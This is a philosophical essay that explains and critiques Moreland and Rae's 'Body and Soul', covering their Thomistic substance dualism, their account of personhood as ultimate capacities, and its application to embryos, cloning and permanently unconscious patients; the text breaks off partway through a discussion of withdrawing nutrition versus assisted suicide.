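# J. P. Moreland and Scott Rae's "Body and Soul": personhood, moral status and artificial systems

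## The book and its case for the soul

*Body & Soul: Human Nature and the Crisis in Ethics* (2000), by J. P. Moreland and Scott B. Rae, is a work of Christian philosophy about what a human person is and what that means for medical ethics. Moreland is a philosopher and Rae an ethicist, both at Biola University's Talbot School of Theology. They argue that a human person is an immaterial soul that forms and animates a body, and that giving up this view has troubling consequences for decisions about abortion, cloning and the care of the dying.

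In the opening chapter, Moreland and Rae write that most people in history, including most Christian thinkers, have believed that human beings are more than their bodies. In their account, this belief declined as brain science, genetics, cloning and artificial intelligence led many people to conclude that a human being is a complicated physical system. Christian scholars also dismissed the soul as a Greek idea that later readers had projected onto the Bible. Moreland and Rae think it is no coincidence that this happened while new medical techniques were raising hard questions about the beginning and end of life. As J. Lanier Burns explains in his review for DTS Voice, they use "crisis" to mean the damage that scientism (roughly, the belief that only science gives real knowledge) has done to ethical and religious values in universities.

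The book's structure follows from that diagnosis. The first six chapters cover the metaphysics of substances, free agency, personal identity and the soul's relation to heredity. Four chapters of ethics then apply the results to the unborn, reproductive technology, genetics and the end of life. If a person is a soul, and the soul is present from conception until death, then embryos and permanently unconscious patients are persons, and the ethics has to start from their personhood. Moreland and Rae call metaphysics and morality "intimately connected", but Corcoran (2003), in *Material Persons, Immaterial Souls and an Ethic of Life*, says they assert this link without ever establishing it.

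### Varieties of dualism

Physicalists hold that everything about a human being, including the mind, is physical. In Moreland and Rae's example, they take "pain" and "C-fiber firing pattern" to be two descriptions of a single event in the nervous system. Property dualists reject that account of the event but agree about what undergoes it. They hold that there is one substance, the body or brain, with both physical and mental capacities, as the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Soul-Body Dualism and Science* describes the position. Substance dualists hold that a person has, or is, an immaterial soul that is not identical to the body or brain.

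In a July 2025 Mind Matters interview, *The Soul and Human Dignity*, Moreland used empathy to illustrate the difference. Neuroscientists have linked empathy to cells called mirror neurons. A physicalist takes empathy to be the activity of those cells. A property dualist takes it to be a non-physical state that depends on the brain, and a substance dualist takes it to be a state of the soul, which uses the brain to operate in the body. Moreland once presented these views to more than a hundred neuroscientists at the US National Institutes of Health. He recalled that none of them challenged his claim that neuroscience alone cannot establish which view is correct.

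Substance dualists disagree about how much the soul does. Followers of Descartes identify it with the mind, which they think acts from outside on the body, a machine that a physicist could describe completely. Moreland and Rae defend what they call Thomistic substance dualism, after the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. They hold that the mind is only one faculty of the soul, which also has capacities for biological life. Moreland (2010) argues in *The Origin of the Soul* that the body could not exist without the soul, though the soul could exist without the body. So a human being contains only one substance, meaning a thing whose unity comes from its own inner nature, and that substance is the soul. It is present in every part of the body and directs the growth of the brain and nervous system, using DNA as one of its tools. On this view, starfish also have souls because they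 are alive.

A dualist can still accept that a blow to the head disrupts thought. Moreland and Rae accept what they call functional holism, the view that soul and body depend on each other in all their ordinary workings. They reject only the further claim that mental life could not exist without a working brain.

### Theology and philosophy before science

Moreland and Rae put biblical teaching and church history first among their sources of knowledge. Philosophy comes next, guided by common sense and each person's awareness of their own inner life. Science comes after that, and ethical knowledge can prompt adjustments to the resulting picture. In a review that quotes the book at length, the philosopher Bruce Reichenbach reports that Moreland and Rae consider science "largely incompetent" to frame or answer questions about the nature of persons (Reichenbach (2002), in *Moreland & Rae, Body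 and Soul*). They give philosophy more authority than science even on some questions about time, space and causation. Russell DiSilvestro, a sympathetic reviewer, explained their concern with method in an article for the bioethics center CBHD (2003). In his view, small choices of method have led Christian writers to versions of physicalism no different in moral substance from the secular ones.

Moreland treats the soul's existence as a philosophical question, partly because more brain scans will not settle the dispute between physicalists and dualists if both expect the same results. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the claim that the soul builds the body, because biologists study how bodies develop.

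Reichenbach calls the neglect of science the book's great shortcoming, and his best example comes from the chapter on genetics. Moreland and Rae contend that DNA "needs a driver". They quote the French geneticist François Jacob, who wrote that the genetic message works only inside a cell and can do nothing by itself, and they take his remark to allow for a soul that gives the DNA its instructions. Reichenbach answers that they have mistaken a context for a cause. DNA needs a cell around it, but it does not follow that anything is steering it. He also finds them inconsistent, because they insist on the difference between metaphysical and scientific questions but then give a metaphysical entity biological jobs such as gene expression. He calls the result a "soul-of-the-gaps". He also does not accept their claim that an organ which evolved from one function to another still *ought* to perform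 the original one. The flap of an ear collects sound, for example, but an elephant's is more important for shedding heat.

This criticism is most damaging to the Thomistic half of the theory, which claims that the immaterial subject of consciousness also grows bodily organs such as the liver. Belief in an immaterial subject is much less vulnerable on its own, because it doesn't require any view about DNA.

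### The arguments for an immaterial self

Moreland and Rae give a theological argument for the soul that takes God and the angels as model persons. Their other arguments rest on the nature of mental states, the unity and sameness of the self, free will, and the conceivability of existing without a body. Moreland has kept developing these, and Rickabaugh and Moreland's *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023) restates them all at length.

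Moreland and Rae also argue from mental states, in a passage Reichenbach quotes from page 158 of the book. They say that the states that make up a person's conscious life are immaterial, and that the kind of states a thing has shows what kind of thing it is. They conclude that a human person is at least an immaterial, mental kind of thing. To show that the states are immaterial, they point to the private, felt quality of experience and to intentionality, the way a thought is *about* something. Moreland made the same point in another July 2025 interview, Mind Matters' *Consciousness and Free Will*, where one example was tasting a lemon. On this view, an account of the neurons and chemistry leaves out what the experience is like, no matter how detailed it becomes.

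A reader can grant that mental states are immaterial and accept only property dualism. Spackman (2013) notes that, on most views, substance dualism entails property dualism but not the reverse, so a brain might have immaterial states and still be a brain. The argument for the soul therefore depends on the premise about kinds. Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, defends this premise by arguing that a capacity is defined by what it is a capacity for. He concludes that capacities for mental states are mental capacities, and holds that a thing's essential capacities make it the kind of thing it is. He compares the brain to a magnet that a man uses to pick up iron filings beyond his reach, and argues that studying the magnet would tell us little about the man. The man and the magnet are plainly two things, but whether a person and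 a brain are two things is the point in dispute.

**Unity and sameness.** Someone looking at a landscape is aware of the whole scene at once. Closer To Truth's *Moreland’s Christian Soul* summarizes Moreland's argument from this fact, which begins with the premise that a brain is an aggregate of separable parts. If different parts handled different pieces of the scene, each would be aware of its own piece, and no collection of partial awarenesses adds up to an awareness of the whole. The thing that sees the landscape must therefore be a true unity, which the brain is not. The book adds an argument about time. A person remains strictly the same individual through change, but an ordered aggregate, such as a car whose owner keeps replacing the parts, does not. A person is therefore not an ordered aggregate.

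The philosopher Tim Bayne wrote a rebuttal of the unity argument for a 2018 collection, according to Oldhoff's *Review of The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism*. His broader complaint, which Moreland quotes, is that physicalists have explained a good deal about consciousness while substance dualists "offer no answer". Unity is a fair test of this complaint. Positing a thing that is one by nature repeats that experience is unified without explaining how the unity comes about. Moreland replies that most dualists don't posit the soul as an explanation, but believe they are directly aware of it. When they do use it to explain something, he says, they are explaining philosophical facts rather than laboratory findings. This reply insulates the soul from neuroscience but relies heavily on introspection. People are certainly aware of themselves, but a physicalist doubts that they are aware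 of themselves *as immaterial*.

Dualists also have difficulty explaining what makes someone the same person over time. If souls change, as they seem to when people learn and forget, a dualist has to say what makes the later soul the same one, a question that already arises for bodies. If souls never change, it is unclear what keeps a particular soul with a particular body from year to year.

Moreland offered a simpler version in the Mind Matters interview. He argued that a person who loses part of the brain is not 60 percent of a person, so persons, unlike physical things, do not come in fractions. This argument is weak because a car without its doors is also a damaged car, not 80 percent of one, yet Moreland and Rae class cars as aggregates.

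**Free will.** Moreland and Rae argue that people are morally responsible for at least some of what they do, and that responsibility requires libertarian freedom, the power to choose or refrain when nothing beforehand has settled the matter. A purely physical system lacks this power, they argue, because physical laws govern everything it does, so people are not purely physical systems. For the claim about physical systems, they can cite an opponent, the atheist biologist William Provine, who held that free will in the traditional sense does not exist. Reedings' *Body & Soul*, a review of the book, reproduces their quotation from him. In 2025 Moreland added a thought experiment in which a mad scientist puts a chip in his brain and makes him punch a passerby, and everyone blames the scientist.

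Compatibilists, who think that responsibility can coexist with determinism, agree about the chip but explain it differently. They say the scientist bypassed Moreland's own reasons and wishes, which ordinary brain activity does not do. Other philosophers defend libertarian freedom without positing a soul. In a 2023 interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog (*Recently Published Book Spotlight*), Rickabaugh and Moreland reject the views of several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, John Searle, Robert Kane, and Kevin Timpe and Jonathan Jacobs. Kane, Timpe and Jacobs matter most here because they try to fit libertarian choice into nature. Rickabaugh and Moreland object to Kane partly because his theory contains no substantial agent to do the choosing. If an account like his nevertheless succeeds, the argument from free will rules out determinism but not physicalism.

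**Existing without a body.** This argument goes back to Descartes. In the book it takes a short form: substance dualism is conceivable and possible, and that is good reason to think it true. Reichenbach dismissed it in passing as dubious. Moreland (2023), in *The Modal Argument and a Rejoinder to Contingent Physicalism*, has since set it out in eight steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If x and y are the same thing, they share all their properties, and they could not have been two different things.
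2. Whatever is wholly physical is so by its very nature, and whatever is wholly spiritual is immaterial by its very nature.
3. There could be a situation in which I exist and nothing physical does.
4. My body is a physical object.
5. So I could exist without my body.
6. So I am not my body, or any other physical object.
7. I am either a physical object or a spiritual substance.
8. So I am a spiritual substance.

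Critics long focused on the claim that a person could exist even if nothing physical did. Being able to imagine something does not make it possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, even though water must contain hydrogen, and people who imagine existing without their bodies may be just as ignorant of their own nature.

Trenton Merricks grants that I could exist in a world without physical objects but denies that my body is physical by nature. On his view, my body is physical but might have been immaterial, so I can still be identical to it. He thinks dualists go wrong by starting from the truth that bodies must be physical. Similarly, a US president must belong to the executive branch, but Bill Clinton, the man, need not have belonged to it. Moreland answers that his own premise concerns the particular object, not the description "body", and that people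 can grasp directly that such an object could not have been immaterial. Moreland has the stronger position here, since few philosophers on either side believe that a bronze statue could have existed as a spirit. The older worry about imagination remains. The article sets it aside, but Rickabaugh and Moreland address it through competing theories of how anyone knows what is possible.

The choice between "physical object" and "spiritual substance" is also incomplete, because it leaves out the view, defended by Aquinas, that a person is a composite of soul and matter. Moreland counts some versions of this view as dualism, but a composite is not *wholly* spiritual.

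### How Thomistic is it?

In *Not Properly a Person*, Van Dyke (2009) identifies two central claims in the book: that the soul is the one substance in a human being, and that the human person is identical to that soul. She argues that Aquinas denied both.

For Aquinas, a particular substance in the strict sense must be able to exist on its own and be a complete member of a species. The human soul meets the first condition, since it survives death, but not the second. It cannot laugh, breathe or sneeze, and it is only part of a human being, as a hand is, though a far more important part because it makes the rest human. Aquinas sometimes called the soul a substance in a looser sense, but he explicitly denied that a soul separated from its body is a person. He held that the person is the living compound of soul and matter, and that death breaks a person's identity in a way that only the resurrection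 of the body can repair. Moreland and Rae hold instead that the person continues to exist without the body.

Van Dyke also thinks that Aquinas had the better theory. If a man called David has blue eyes but is an immaterial soul, it is hard to see how the blueness could belong to him. His body is blue-eyed, but Moreland and Rae deny that his body is the substance that owns his properties. They must also say either that his body is part of his soul, which is odd for something immaterial, or that it is no part of David. Burns raised a milder form of the same doubt in DTS Voice, wondering whether they had overreacted to physicalism and demoted the body more than they needed to.

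Moreland and Rae anticipated part of this criticism. In a passage that Van Dyke quotes, they say they do not claim to follow Aquinas "in all details" but believe they have kept to the spirit of his thought and often to the letter. Their first chapter acknowledges that some Thomistic dualists identify the person with the composite and others with the soul. Moreland later remarked that Calvin may not have been a Calvinist either, and he complained of a fashion for showing that Aquinas was never really a dualist. This defense of the label is only partly convincing, since the nature of the person is hardly a detail, and it does nothing to resolve the problem of David's eyes.

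Moreland's more recent work starts from a weaker thesis. In the interview with the Blog of the APA, he and Rickabaugh define "mere substance dualism" as the view that a human person consists of a soul and a physical body, could exist without the body but not without the soul, and has a mental life that the soul possesses and unifies. This definition leaves open whether the person *is* the soul and whether the soul builds the body, so it avoids both Van Dyke's objection about personhood and Reichenbach's about DNA. Moreland has not given up the stronger claims, though. His eight-step argument of the same year concludes that the self is wholly spiritual, and in the 2025 conversations with Mind Matters he still described the soul as organizing the body, now comparing that role to what scientists call information.

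## What makes something a person

Moreland and Rae hold that a person is something whose nature includes capacities such as reasoning and choosing. Having a soul is not enough, on their view, because even a starfish has one but cannot reason or choose. Their concept of a person therefore depends on a theory of what a nature is. Moreland (1995) had worked out much of that theory in *Humanness, Personhood, and The Right to Die*, five years before the book, while arguing against Robert Wennberg, a Christian philosopher who held that permanently unconscious patients are no longer persons.

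### Substances and property-things

A dog is a *substance* and a car is a *property-thing*. A dog's unity comes from an essence inside it, which directs its growth from puppy to adult. Moreland and Mitchell (1995) point out in *Is the Human Person a Substance or a Property-thing?* that the materials in a car have no tendency to become one, so someone has to arrange them. Russell DiSilvestro, reviewing Moreland and Rae, called the two classes organisms and mechanisms. His labels are a little narrow, because Moreland says that a law of nature can also impose order on parts from outside.

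In a substance, the whole makes the parts what they are. Moreland defines a chamber of the heart by its role in the heart, the heart by its role in the circulatory system, and that system by its role in the organism. A car, by contrast, is just pre-existing parts in a certain arrangement, so a car door leaning against a garage wall is still a car door. Moreland follows Aristotle in holding that a severed hand is no longer human, as its decay will soon show. In the book, he and Rae call such a hand "merely a heap of atoms and other parts."

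Reichenbach quotes that line but doubts it. He imagines a surgical team about to reattach a hand, and someone asking for the human hand in the cooler, "not the simian one." The request makes sense. He also asks whether a plant stops being a substance when someone uproots it. A hand on ice cannot last long, but he thinks this has no bearing on what it is. Moreland could answer that a severed hand has lost the function that defined it, but he still counts a detached car door as a car door, even though it has lost its function too. Organisms do differ from machines in that a body keeps its hands alive and a car does nothing similar for its doors, but it doesn't follow that a hand becomes something else when it is cut off. Van Dyke notes that even Aquinas recognized a looser sense in which an amputated hand counts as a particular substance.

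Substances and property-things also differ in whether they survive a change of parts. A dog that loses a tooth or sheds its fur is the same dog afterward, but a car, strictly speaking, does not survive the loss of any part. Philosophers call this principle mereological essentialism. Moreland and Rae write that "if the object gains or loses parts, it is a different object." Beckwith (2004), in *The Explanatory Power of the Substance View of Persons*, quotes the line and also applies the principle to cruise ships and computers. On this principle, a car with a new tire is a different car, and its owner calls it "the same car" only for convenience.

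Moreland and Rae expand these contrasts into seven marks of a substance, which Van Dyke lists. A substance owns its properties, is a unified whole, stays the same through change and changes in lawlike ways. It shares an essence with the other members of its natural kind, tends toward fully realizing that essence, and is one particular individual. Moreland and Mitchell argue that human beings are substances by appealing to the unity of body and mind, sameness over time, lawlike growth and free will. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute all four.

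Identical twins look like a problem for this account, because a deeply unified thing should not be able to split in two. Moreland replies that some substances can generate new ones, as a starfish does when a piece breaks off, and that biologists have to discover which ones can. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory compatible with whatever biologists find about splitting, so those findings are not evidence for or against it.

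### Levels of capacity

For Moreland, a thing's inner nature is a structure of capacities at different levels. He speaks English but not Russian, so he has a *first-order capacity* to speak English but only a *second-order capacity* for Russian, meaning that he can gain the first-order capacity by learning the language. The example comes from the 1995 article and also appears in Moreland and Wallace (1995), *Aquinas versus Locke and Descartes on the Human Person and End-of-Life Ethics*. Above these are higher capacities, up to the *ultimate capacities* that a thing has solely because it belongs to its natural kind. An acorn has the ultimate capacity to draw nourishment from the soil, though it cannot do so until it has grown roots.

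A thing can lose a lower capacity and keep the higher one. Moreland could once solve differential equations and no longer can, but he could learn again. A metal bar stops reflecting certain kinds of light when heated and reflects them again when it cools. A color-blind child lacks a lower capacity needed to develop a higher one. Moreland argues that the ultimate capacity remains even when nobody can reverse the loss, because it belongs to the thing's nature, and a thing that lost its nature would cease to exist. Beckwith gives the example of a kitten that dies before it ever purrs. The kitten was still a cat, whereas a dog that cannot purr lacks nothing that belongs to its nature.

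The examples support less than Moreland claims. When a bar cools or a lapsed mathematician studies, the lower capacity returns, which is evidence that the higher one was there all along. An irreversible loss offers no such evidence, and by Moreland's own account, losing a lower capacity does not show whether the higher one is still there. The claim that ultimate capacities always remain therefore depends on his theory of natures, which the examples illustrate but do not prove.

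### Persons as a genus

In the 1995 article, Moreland treats "person" as a genus and "human" as one of its species, just as "colored" is a genus and "red" one of its species. Every human is a person, as every red thing is colored, but there can be persons who are not human, and he gives Martians and angels as examples. A person must be some particular kind of person, such as divine, human or angelic, just as a colored thing must be some particular color. In the book, Moreland and Rae keep the conclusion that every human is a person, writing that for a Thomist it is "impossible for there to be a human nonperson."

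Moreland describes a person as "a certain kind of living entity" with a fairly standard set of ultimate capacities, such as intellect and will. He offers this as a general characterization, not a full definition. "Living" cannot mean biologically alive, since God and angels have no bodies. In the book, he and Rae say that personhood consists of ultimate capacities for thought, belief, sensation, emotion, volition, desire and intentionality. They also adopt the sixth-century philosopher Boethius's definition of a person as an individual substance with a rational nature. Van Dyke noticed that they later reword this as "immaterial substances with a rational nature", which builds their dualism into the definition.

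The comparison with color illustrates the genus claim but does not establish it, because some words, such as "adult", describe a human being for only part of a life. Animalists, as Corcoran describes them, think "person" is such a word. On their view, each of us is essentially an animal, was once a human nonperson, and might become one again. Moreland argues that only the genus model lets "person" mean the same thing for every person. If human persons needed a working brain and divine persons did not, he says, the word would have two meanings. That does not follow, because "fly" means the same thing for a bird, which needs wings to do it, as for a balloon, which needs hot air.

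Olson and Witt, in *Against Person Essentialism*, criticize the idea that every person is essentially a person, where being a person means having special mental properties such as intelligence and self-consciousness. They argue that this view has grave difficulty accounting for the mental powers of fetuses and people with dementia. Moreland avoids this difficulty by defining persons by their ultimate capacities, which he thinks every human being has in full. The drawback is that a person may have no abilities that indicate personhood.

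### God and angels as clear cases

In the book's first chapter, Moreland and Rae use this concept of a person in an argument for the soul. Reichenbach reproduces it, and its steps run roughly as follows:

1. God is the clearest example of a person, and angels are arguably persons too.
2. God and angels are immaterial.
3. Anything is a person if and only if it resembles these clear examples in the relevant way.
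4. The relevant resemblance is personhood, which consists of ultimate capacities for thought, emotion, will and so on.
5. None of these capacities is physical, so personhood is not physical either.
6. So human persons, as persons, are immaterial substances.

Moreland and Rae first conclude, in a passage Burns quotes in his review for DTS Voice, that it is "at least consistent" for something to be both a person and an immaterial spirit. Anyone who accepts the first two steps has to accept this. The conclusion rules out the view that every person must have a body but leaves open whether *human* persons must have one.

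The conclusion in step 6 is much stronger, and resemblance to God does not establish it. God is also uncreated, but nobody infers that human persons are. Moreland and Rae need to show that the relevant resemblance includes immateriality, and the genus model makes this harder. In the 1995 article, Moreland says that the species, not the genus, explains how humans differ from other persons. Having a body could be one of those differences, just as squares and circles are both shapes but only squares have corners. Aquinas took this position. Van Dyke points out that he applied Boethius's definition to God, angels and humans alike, and still held that flesh and bones belong to the meaning of "human person".

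Step 5 is meant to close the gap, and Moreland and Rae say they will argue for it later in the book. The comparison with God and angels is unnecessary if their later arguments about mental states succeed, and it cannot replace those arguments if they fail. Property dualists could also accept step 5 and still reject step 6. The argument from clear cases therefore shows someone who already believes in God that persons *can* be immaterial, but it does not show that human persons are immaterial.

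The result also depends on which cases seem clear. Wennberg started from an adult human being who can think, feel, choose and act. Starting from God does not count against him on this point. Christians usually understand God's powers as never dormant, so a comparison with God cannot settle whether a capacity that an individual will never be able to use is enough to make that individual a person.

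### The functional view

Wennberg held that a human is any organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, while a person is a being that has developed capacities for thought, will, feeling and action. Moreland interprets him as saying that personhood depends on a working brain much as wetness depends on the arrangement of water molecules. Steam consists of the same molecules but is not wet, and a human body can likewise go on living after the person has gone. Other writers list different abilities. Moreland and Mitchell cite Mary Ann Warren, whose list includes consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and a concept of oneself. Joseph Fletcher added self-control, a sense of past and future, the ability to relate to others, and curiosity.

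Against the functional view, Moreland argues that sleepers lack first-order capacities of consciousness, since they have to wake up before they can choose anything. If those capacities made someone a person, people would stop being persons whenever they fell asleep. He concludes that defenders of the view have to count higher-order capacities, and that permanently unconscious patients have those too.

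A philosopher on AskPhilosophers replies that someone asleep or under anesthesia still has the capacity to do multiplication tables but cannot exercise it. Moreland's own example supports this reply. An English speaker who falls asleep does not have to relearn the language in the morning, so even while asleep they differ from someone who never learned it. Wennberg's further defense was that a person is absent only when the potential to develop mental capacities is also gone.

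Beckwith offers a harder case, in which his imaginary Uncle Jed spends two years in a coma and wakes without memories, language or self-awareness, so he has to learn everything again, as an infant does. It seems wrong to kill Jed during the coma, even though he has no stored abilities then, and Beckwith thinks only his basic capacities as a human being can explain why. The philosopher David Boonin, considering a similar case, accepts that such a patient would not have the same right to life as other adults, and says that critics cannot simply assume otherwise. Many readers will side with Beckwith about Jed, but the fact that Jed will recover may explain their reaction just as well as his nature does. Beckwith concedes that if Jed were never going to wake, his doctors could legitimately ask whether to continue treatment.

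Another way to deal with sleep and coma is to specify how soon consciousness must be able to return. The dualist Richard Swinburne held that a person still exists while the soul is not functioning if normal bodily processes or available techniques would make it function again fairly quickly. Moreland and Wallace find this criterion arbitrary, and report that Swinburne acknowledged that it was. The criterion would also make a patient's existence depend partly on what treatments doctors had available.

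People differ in how well they think and exercise their will, and Moreland sees no natural upper limit to these abilities. If personhood consisted of them, he argues, some people would be more fully persons than others, and equal rights would be impossible. Ultimate capacities avoid this problem because a thing has them by belonging to a kind, and belonging to a kind is not a matter of degree. He also questions Wennberg's claim that a child becomes fully a person and then goes on developing. If personhood consists of the abilities that are still developing, it is hard to see how the child could already be fully a person.

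A defender of the functional view can reply that everyone above a certain threshold of ability counts equally as a person. Legal adulthood works this way. Age comes in degrees, but a forty-year-old is not more of a legal adult than a twenty-year-old. The defender then has to explain where the threshold lies and why. Moreland considers such judgments arbitrary, which is a serious objection but does not refute the functional view.

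Moreland objects that, on Wennberg's view, his mother never carried *him* in her body, because he came into existence only later, when the developing human became a person. Corcoran replies on behalf of the constitution view, which holds that a human animal makes up a person without being identical to that person. On this view, people can truly say that they were once fetuses, in the sense that the animal that now constitutes them was once a fetus. This preserves the ordinary way of speaking, but Moreland means that the person and the fetus are literally the same individual.

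### Recognizing an ultimate capacity

If working abilities do not make something a person, observers need another way to tell whether it has an ultimate capacity. Moreland and Mitchell warn against confusing what a thing is with how people find out about it, writing that "a thing is what it is, not what it does." The distinction is sound, but it leaves open what would count as evidence of an ultimate capacity.

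In practice, people judge an individual's capacities by looking at other members of its kind. They know that a kitten has the capacity to purr because grown cats purr, and they credit a newborn with a capacity for reason because human adults reason. Working abilities therefore still matter as evidence, even if they are not what makes someone a person, because some members of a kind have to display an ability before anyone has grounds for attributing the capacity for it to the others.

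This method assumes that members of a species share a nature, which evolution makes controversial. Moreland quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher David Hull, who argued that evolving species cannot have the fixed natures of traditional philosophy. J. M. Thoday went further and suggested that there are as many human natures as there are people. Moreland and Mitchell reply that something must unite all individuals called human, and that only a universal human nature can. But common descent also unites them, and it does not guarantee that every member of the species has the same capacities.

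Irreversible loss is a harder case, because when recovery is impossible, nothing observable distinguishes a human being who keeps an ultimate capacity for thought from one who has lost it. Moreland's answer is partly theological, since he thinks God will restore the missing lower-order capacities to the same person in the afterlife. One of his objections to Wennberg was that no inspection of a brain could establish that personhood had emerged from it, whereas anyone can check whether water is wet. That objection applies here too, since no inspection of a brain reveals an ultimate capacity.

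Moreland's Martians raise a different difficulty, because someone who met the first one would know nothing about what was normal for its kind. Moreland says people do not recognize persons by checking them against a cluster of properties, but he does not describe another method. The observer would have to judge from what the Martian said and did.

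## Moral status at the beginning and end of life

Moreland and Rae developed their concept of a person for use in medicine. To justify a rule against harming embryos and unconscious patients, they need to show that these are persons and also make a claim about *moral status*. A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake and others can wrong it. Moreland and Rae assume that every person has full moral status, and few of their opponents would disagree. But each of their verdicts also needs a more specific moral principle, and some of those principles are much easier to dispute than this assumption.

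### From personhood to verdicts

In a passage that Reedings quotes, Moreland and Rae write that "zygotes, embryos, fetuses, newborns, children and adults are all persons" at different stages of maturity. As Reichenbach explains, they hold that the soul joins the body at conception, so anyone who intentionally kills an embryo without justification destroys a person. According to RamistThomist, who reviewed the book on an internet forum, Moreland and Rae conclude only that clones "probably" have souls.

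The table pairs the main verdicts with a reconstruction of the moral premise that each one needs.

| Issue | Verdict | Moral premise needed besides personhood |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Wrong | A woman's claim over her own body does not justify killing a person |
| Embryo research | Wrong if it intentionally kills embryos | Benefits to other people do not justify killing a person |
| Reproductive technology | Wrong if it intentionally kills embryos | The wish for a child does not justify killing a person |
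| Cloning | Wrong if it intentionally kills embryos | How a person came into existence makes no difference to their moral status |
| Surgery on a fetus | A pregnant woman has a duty to accept it | A child's total dependence obliges its mother to undergo surgery |
| Assisted suicide | Wrong | A person's request does not justify helping them to die |
| Persistent vegetative state | Doctors may withhold treatment, including food and water | Nobody has to prolong a person's life with futile or unwanted treatment |

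Ganssle (2005), in *Metaphysics, Ethics and Personhood*, reports that Moreland and Rae think the argument for abortion from a woman's right over her body succeeds only if the fetus is not a person. Their reply is incomplete, because someone can accept that a fetus is a person and still deny that any person has a right to live inside another's body without her consent. Ganssle himself grants that, given a suitable moral principle, someone can consistently believe that a fetus is a person and support abortion.

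The duty to accept fetal surgery is even harder to derive from personhood. A five-year-old with kidney failure is also a person, but many people would admire a parent who donated a kidney to the child and still not think every parent must do so. Moreland and Rae reply that a fetus's total dependence on its mother heightens her obligation, but a child whose only matching donor is a parent may be just as dependent.

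An embryo's personhood is also no reason to object to fertility treatment or cloning in which no embryo dies. A critic of those procedures would need a separate argument about how people should come to have children.

### Where souls come from

The book's conclusions about embryos require a soul to be present from the start. Some critics have cited identical twins, clones and frozen embryos as evidence against dualism, and Moreland replied to these critics in his 2010 article on the soul's origin.

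Christians have traditionally given two accounts of the soul's origin. *Creationists*, in a sense unrelated to the debate over evolution, hold that God creates each soul from nothing. *Traducians* hold that reproduction generates the soul at conception, through powers God gave to living things. The early Christian writer Tertullian thought a child's soul was a fragment of its father's, but Moreland rejects this because souls have no separable parts. In the version he takes seriously, egg and sperm have "soulish potentialities", and a new soul comes into being when they unite.

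Identical twins form when an embryo splits in its first days, while each of its cells can still grow into a complete organism. Critics argue that souls cannot split, so the embryo had no soul before it divided. A creationist can answer that God made the physical conditions for a human body so that souls could have bodies, and that God therefore supplies a soul whenever those conditions occur, whether through fertilization, twinning or cloning.

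Traducians can appeal to Moreland's example of a starfish piece that breaks off and grows into a new animal. The piece already had the potential to develop into a new organism with its own soul, and the original soul loses no part. The cells involved in twinning and cloning may have a similar potential. On this account, nothing in the concept of a soul limits in advance what can give rise to one. Moreland uses table salt to show that physical changes could do so. If sodium and chlorine each have an immaterial essence, then combining them replaces two essences with a third.

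Frozen embryos are easier to explain, because a thing can exist without functioning. On either account, the embryo can have a soul whose powers are dormant, like the life in an acorn. A creationist who follows Descartes could also say that God has not yet created its soul.

These replies show that a dualist can accept twinning and cloning, which was Moreland's aim, but they don't explain what happens to the first embryo's soul. A starfish that loses an arm is plainly the original animal, but when an embryo divides evenly, neither half is a better candidate for the person who was there before. Moreland and Rae hold that a soul never ceases to exist once God has created it, so they would have to say either that the original soul stays with one twin for no discoverable reason or that it has already gone to the afterlife.

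The replies also do not show that the soul arrives at conception. Reichenbach quotes a suggestion in the book that "any cell" has soulish potentialities. If that potential were enough to make something a person, every skin cell would be a person, so only an actual soul can count. Whether an embryo is a person then depends on when its soul arrives, and a Cartesian creationist can place that at any time between conception and birth. Eberl (2005), in *Aquinas's Account of Human Embryogenesis and Recent Interpretations*, explains that Aquinas did not consider an embryo a person until a rational soul informed its body. Corcoran mentions readings of Aquinas that put this at around the third month. On those readings, every human being is a person, but a two-week-old embryo is not yet a human being.

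Scholars now generally reject Aquinas's account because it relied on medieval biology, so Moreland and Rae have good reason to depart from it. But their claim that the soul is present from conception is still a separate premise. It would be harder to defend if Hasker (2013), in *The Dialectic of Soul and Body*, is right that Moreland's view points toward a soul that emerges from the body, since a single cell may not be organized enough to produce one.

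### A permanently unconscious patient

A patient in a persistent vegetative state sleeps, wakes and breathes without a machine but has no awareness of herself or her surroundings. Moreland and Wallace hold that a person is present as long as the body functions as a biological unity, because the soul makes it function that way. Needing a respirator would not show that her soul had gone. In their view, she has lost her working mental abilities but not her ultimate capacities, so she is still fully a person even if she will never recover.

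Clary (2015), in *Feeding the Dead?*, recounts the evangelical theologian Robert Rakestraw's 1992 argument that vegetative patients are "theologically dead" because disease or injury has completely destroyed the cerebral cortex. Moreland and Rae replied that Rakestraw was treating a person as a property-thing. Clary disputes the medical claim, citing researchers in Glasgow who examined the brains of 49 vegetative patients after death and found a completely normal cortex in seven and only minor bruising of it in another 21. Moreland and Rae consider these patients persons whatever the state of the cortex, but their judgment that treatment is futile depends on medical facts. Clary's evidence is a reason for caution about calling any particular patient permanently unconscious.

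Rakestraw believed that if the patient was alive, nobody could withdraw her food and water. Moreland and Rae reject that inference because they think recognizing her as a person does not oblige doctors to provide every treatment that would keep her alive. The treatment may be futile, and even if it is not, it "may still be refused". They count ventilation, nutrition and hydration among these treatments, and they take the same view of comatose patients and of infants with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain from birth.

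The Vatican also regards vegetative patients as persons but reaches the opposite conclusion on feeding. According to the Catholic Health Association's *The Dignity of Being Human*, the Vatican's doctrinal office considers food and water, even through a tube, an ordinary means of preserving life. Doctors may not withdraw them even when they are morally certain that the patient will never regain consciousness. Smith, in *ANH and PVS Patients*, quotes two versions of the US Catholic bishops' directive. The earlier version contains a presumption in favor of feeding if the benefits outweigh the burdens, while the later one makes feeding an obligation in principle and mentions the persistent vegetative state. That change required a different view of what people must do for a person in this condition, but not a new view of personhood.

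Reichenbach asks why Moreland and Rae permit the withdrawal of food and water but not assisted suicide. He considers several possible differences and rejects them all:

- **Futility.** Feeding does keep these patients alive. Karen Ann Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan, two Americans whose families went to court over their care, survived for almost a decade with such help. If feeding is futile because it will not cure them, then so is continued care for a terminally ill person who asks to die.
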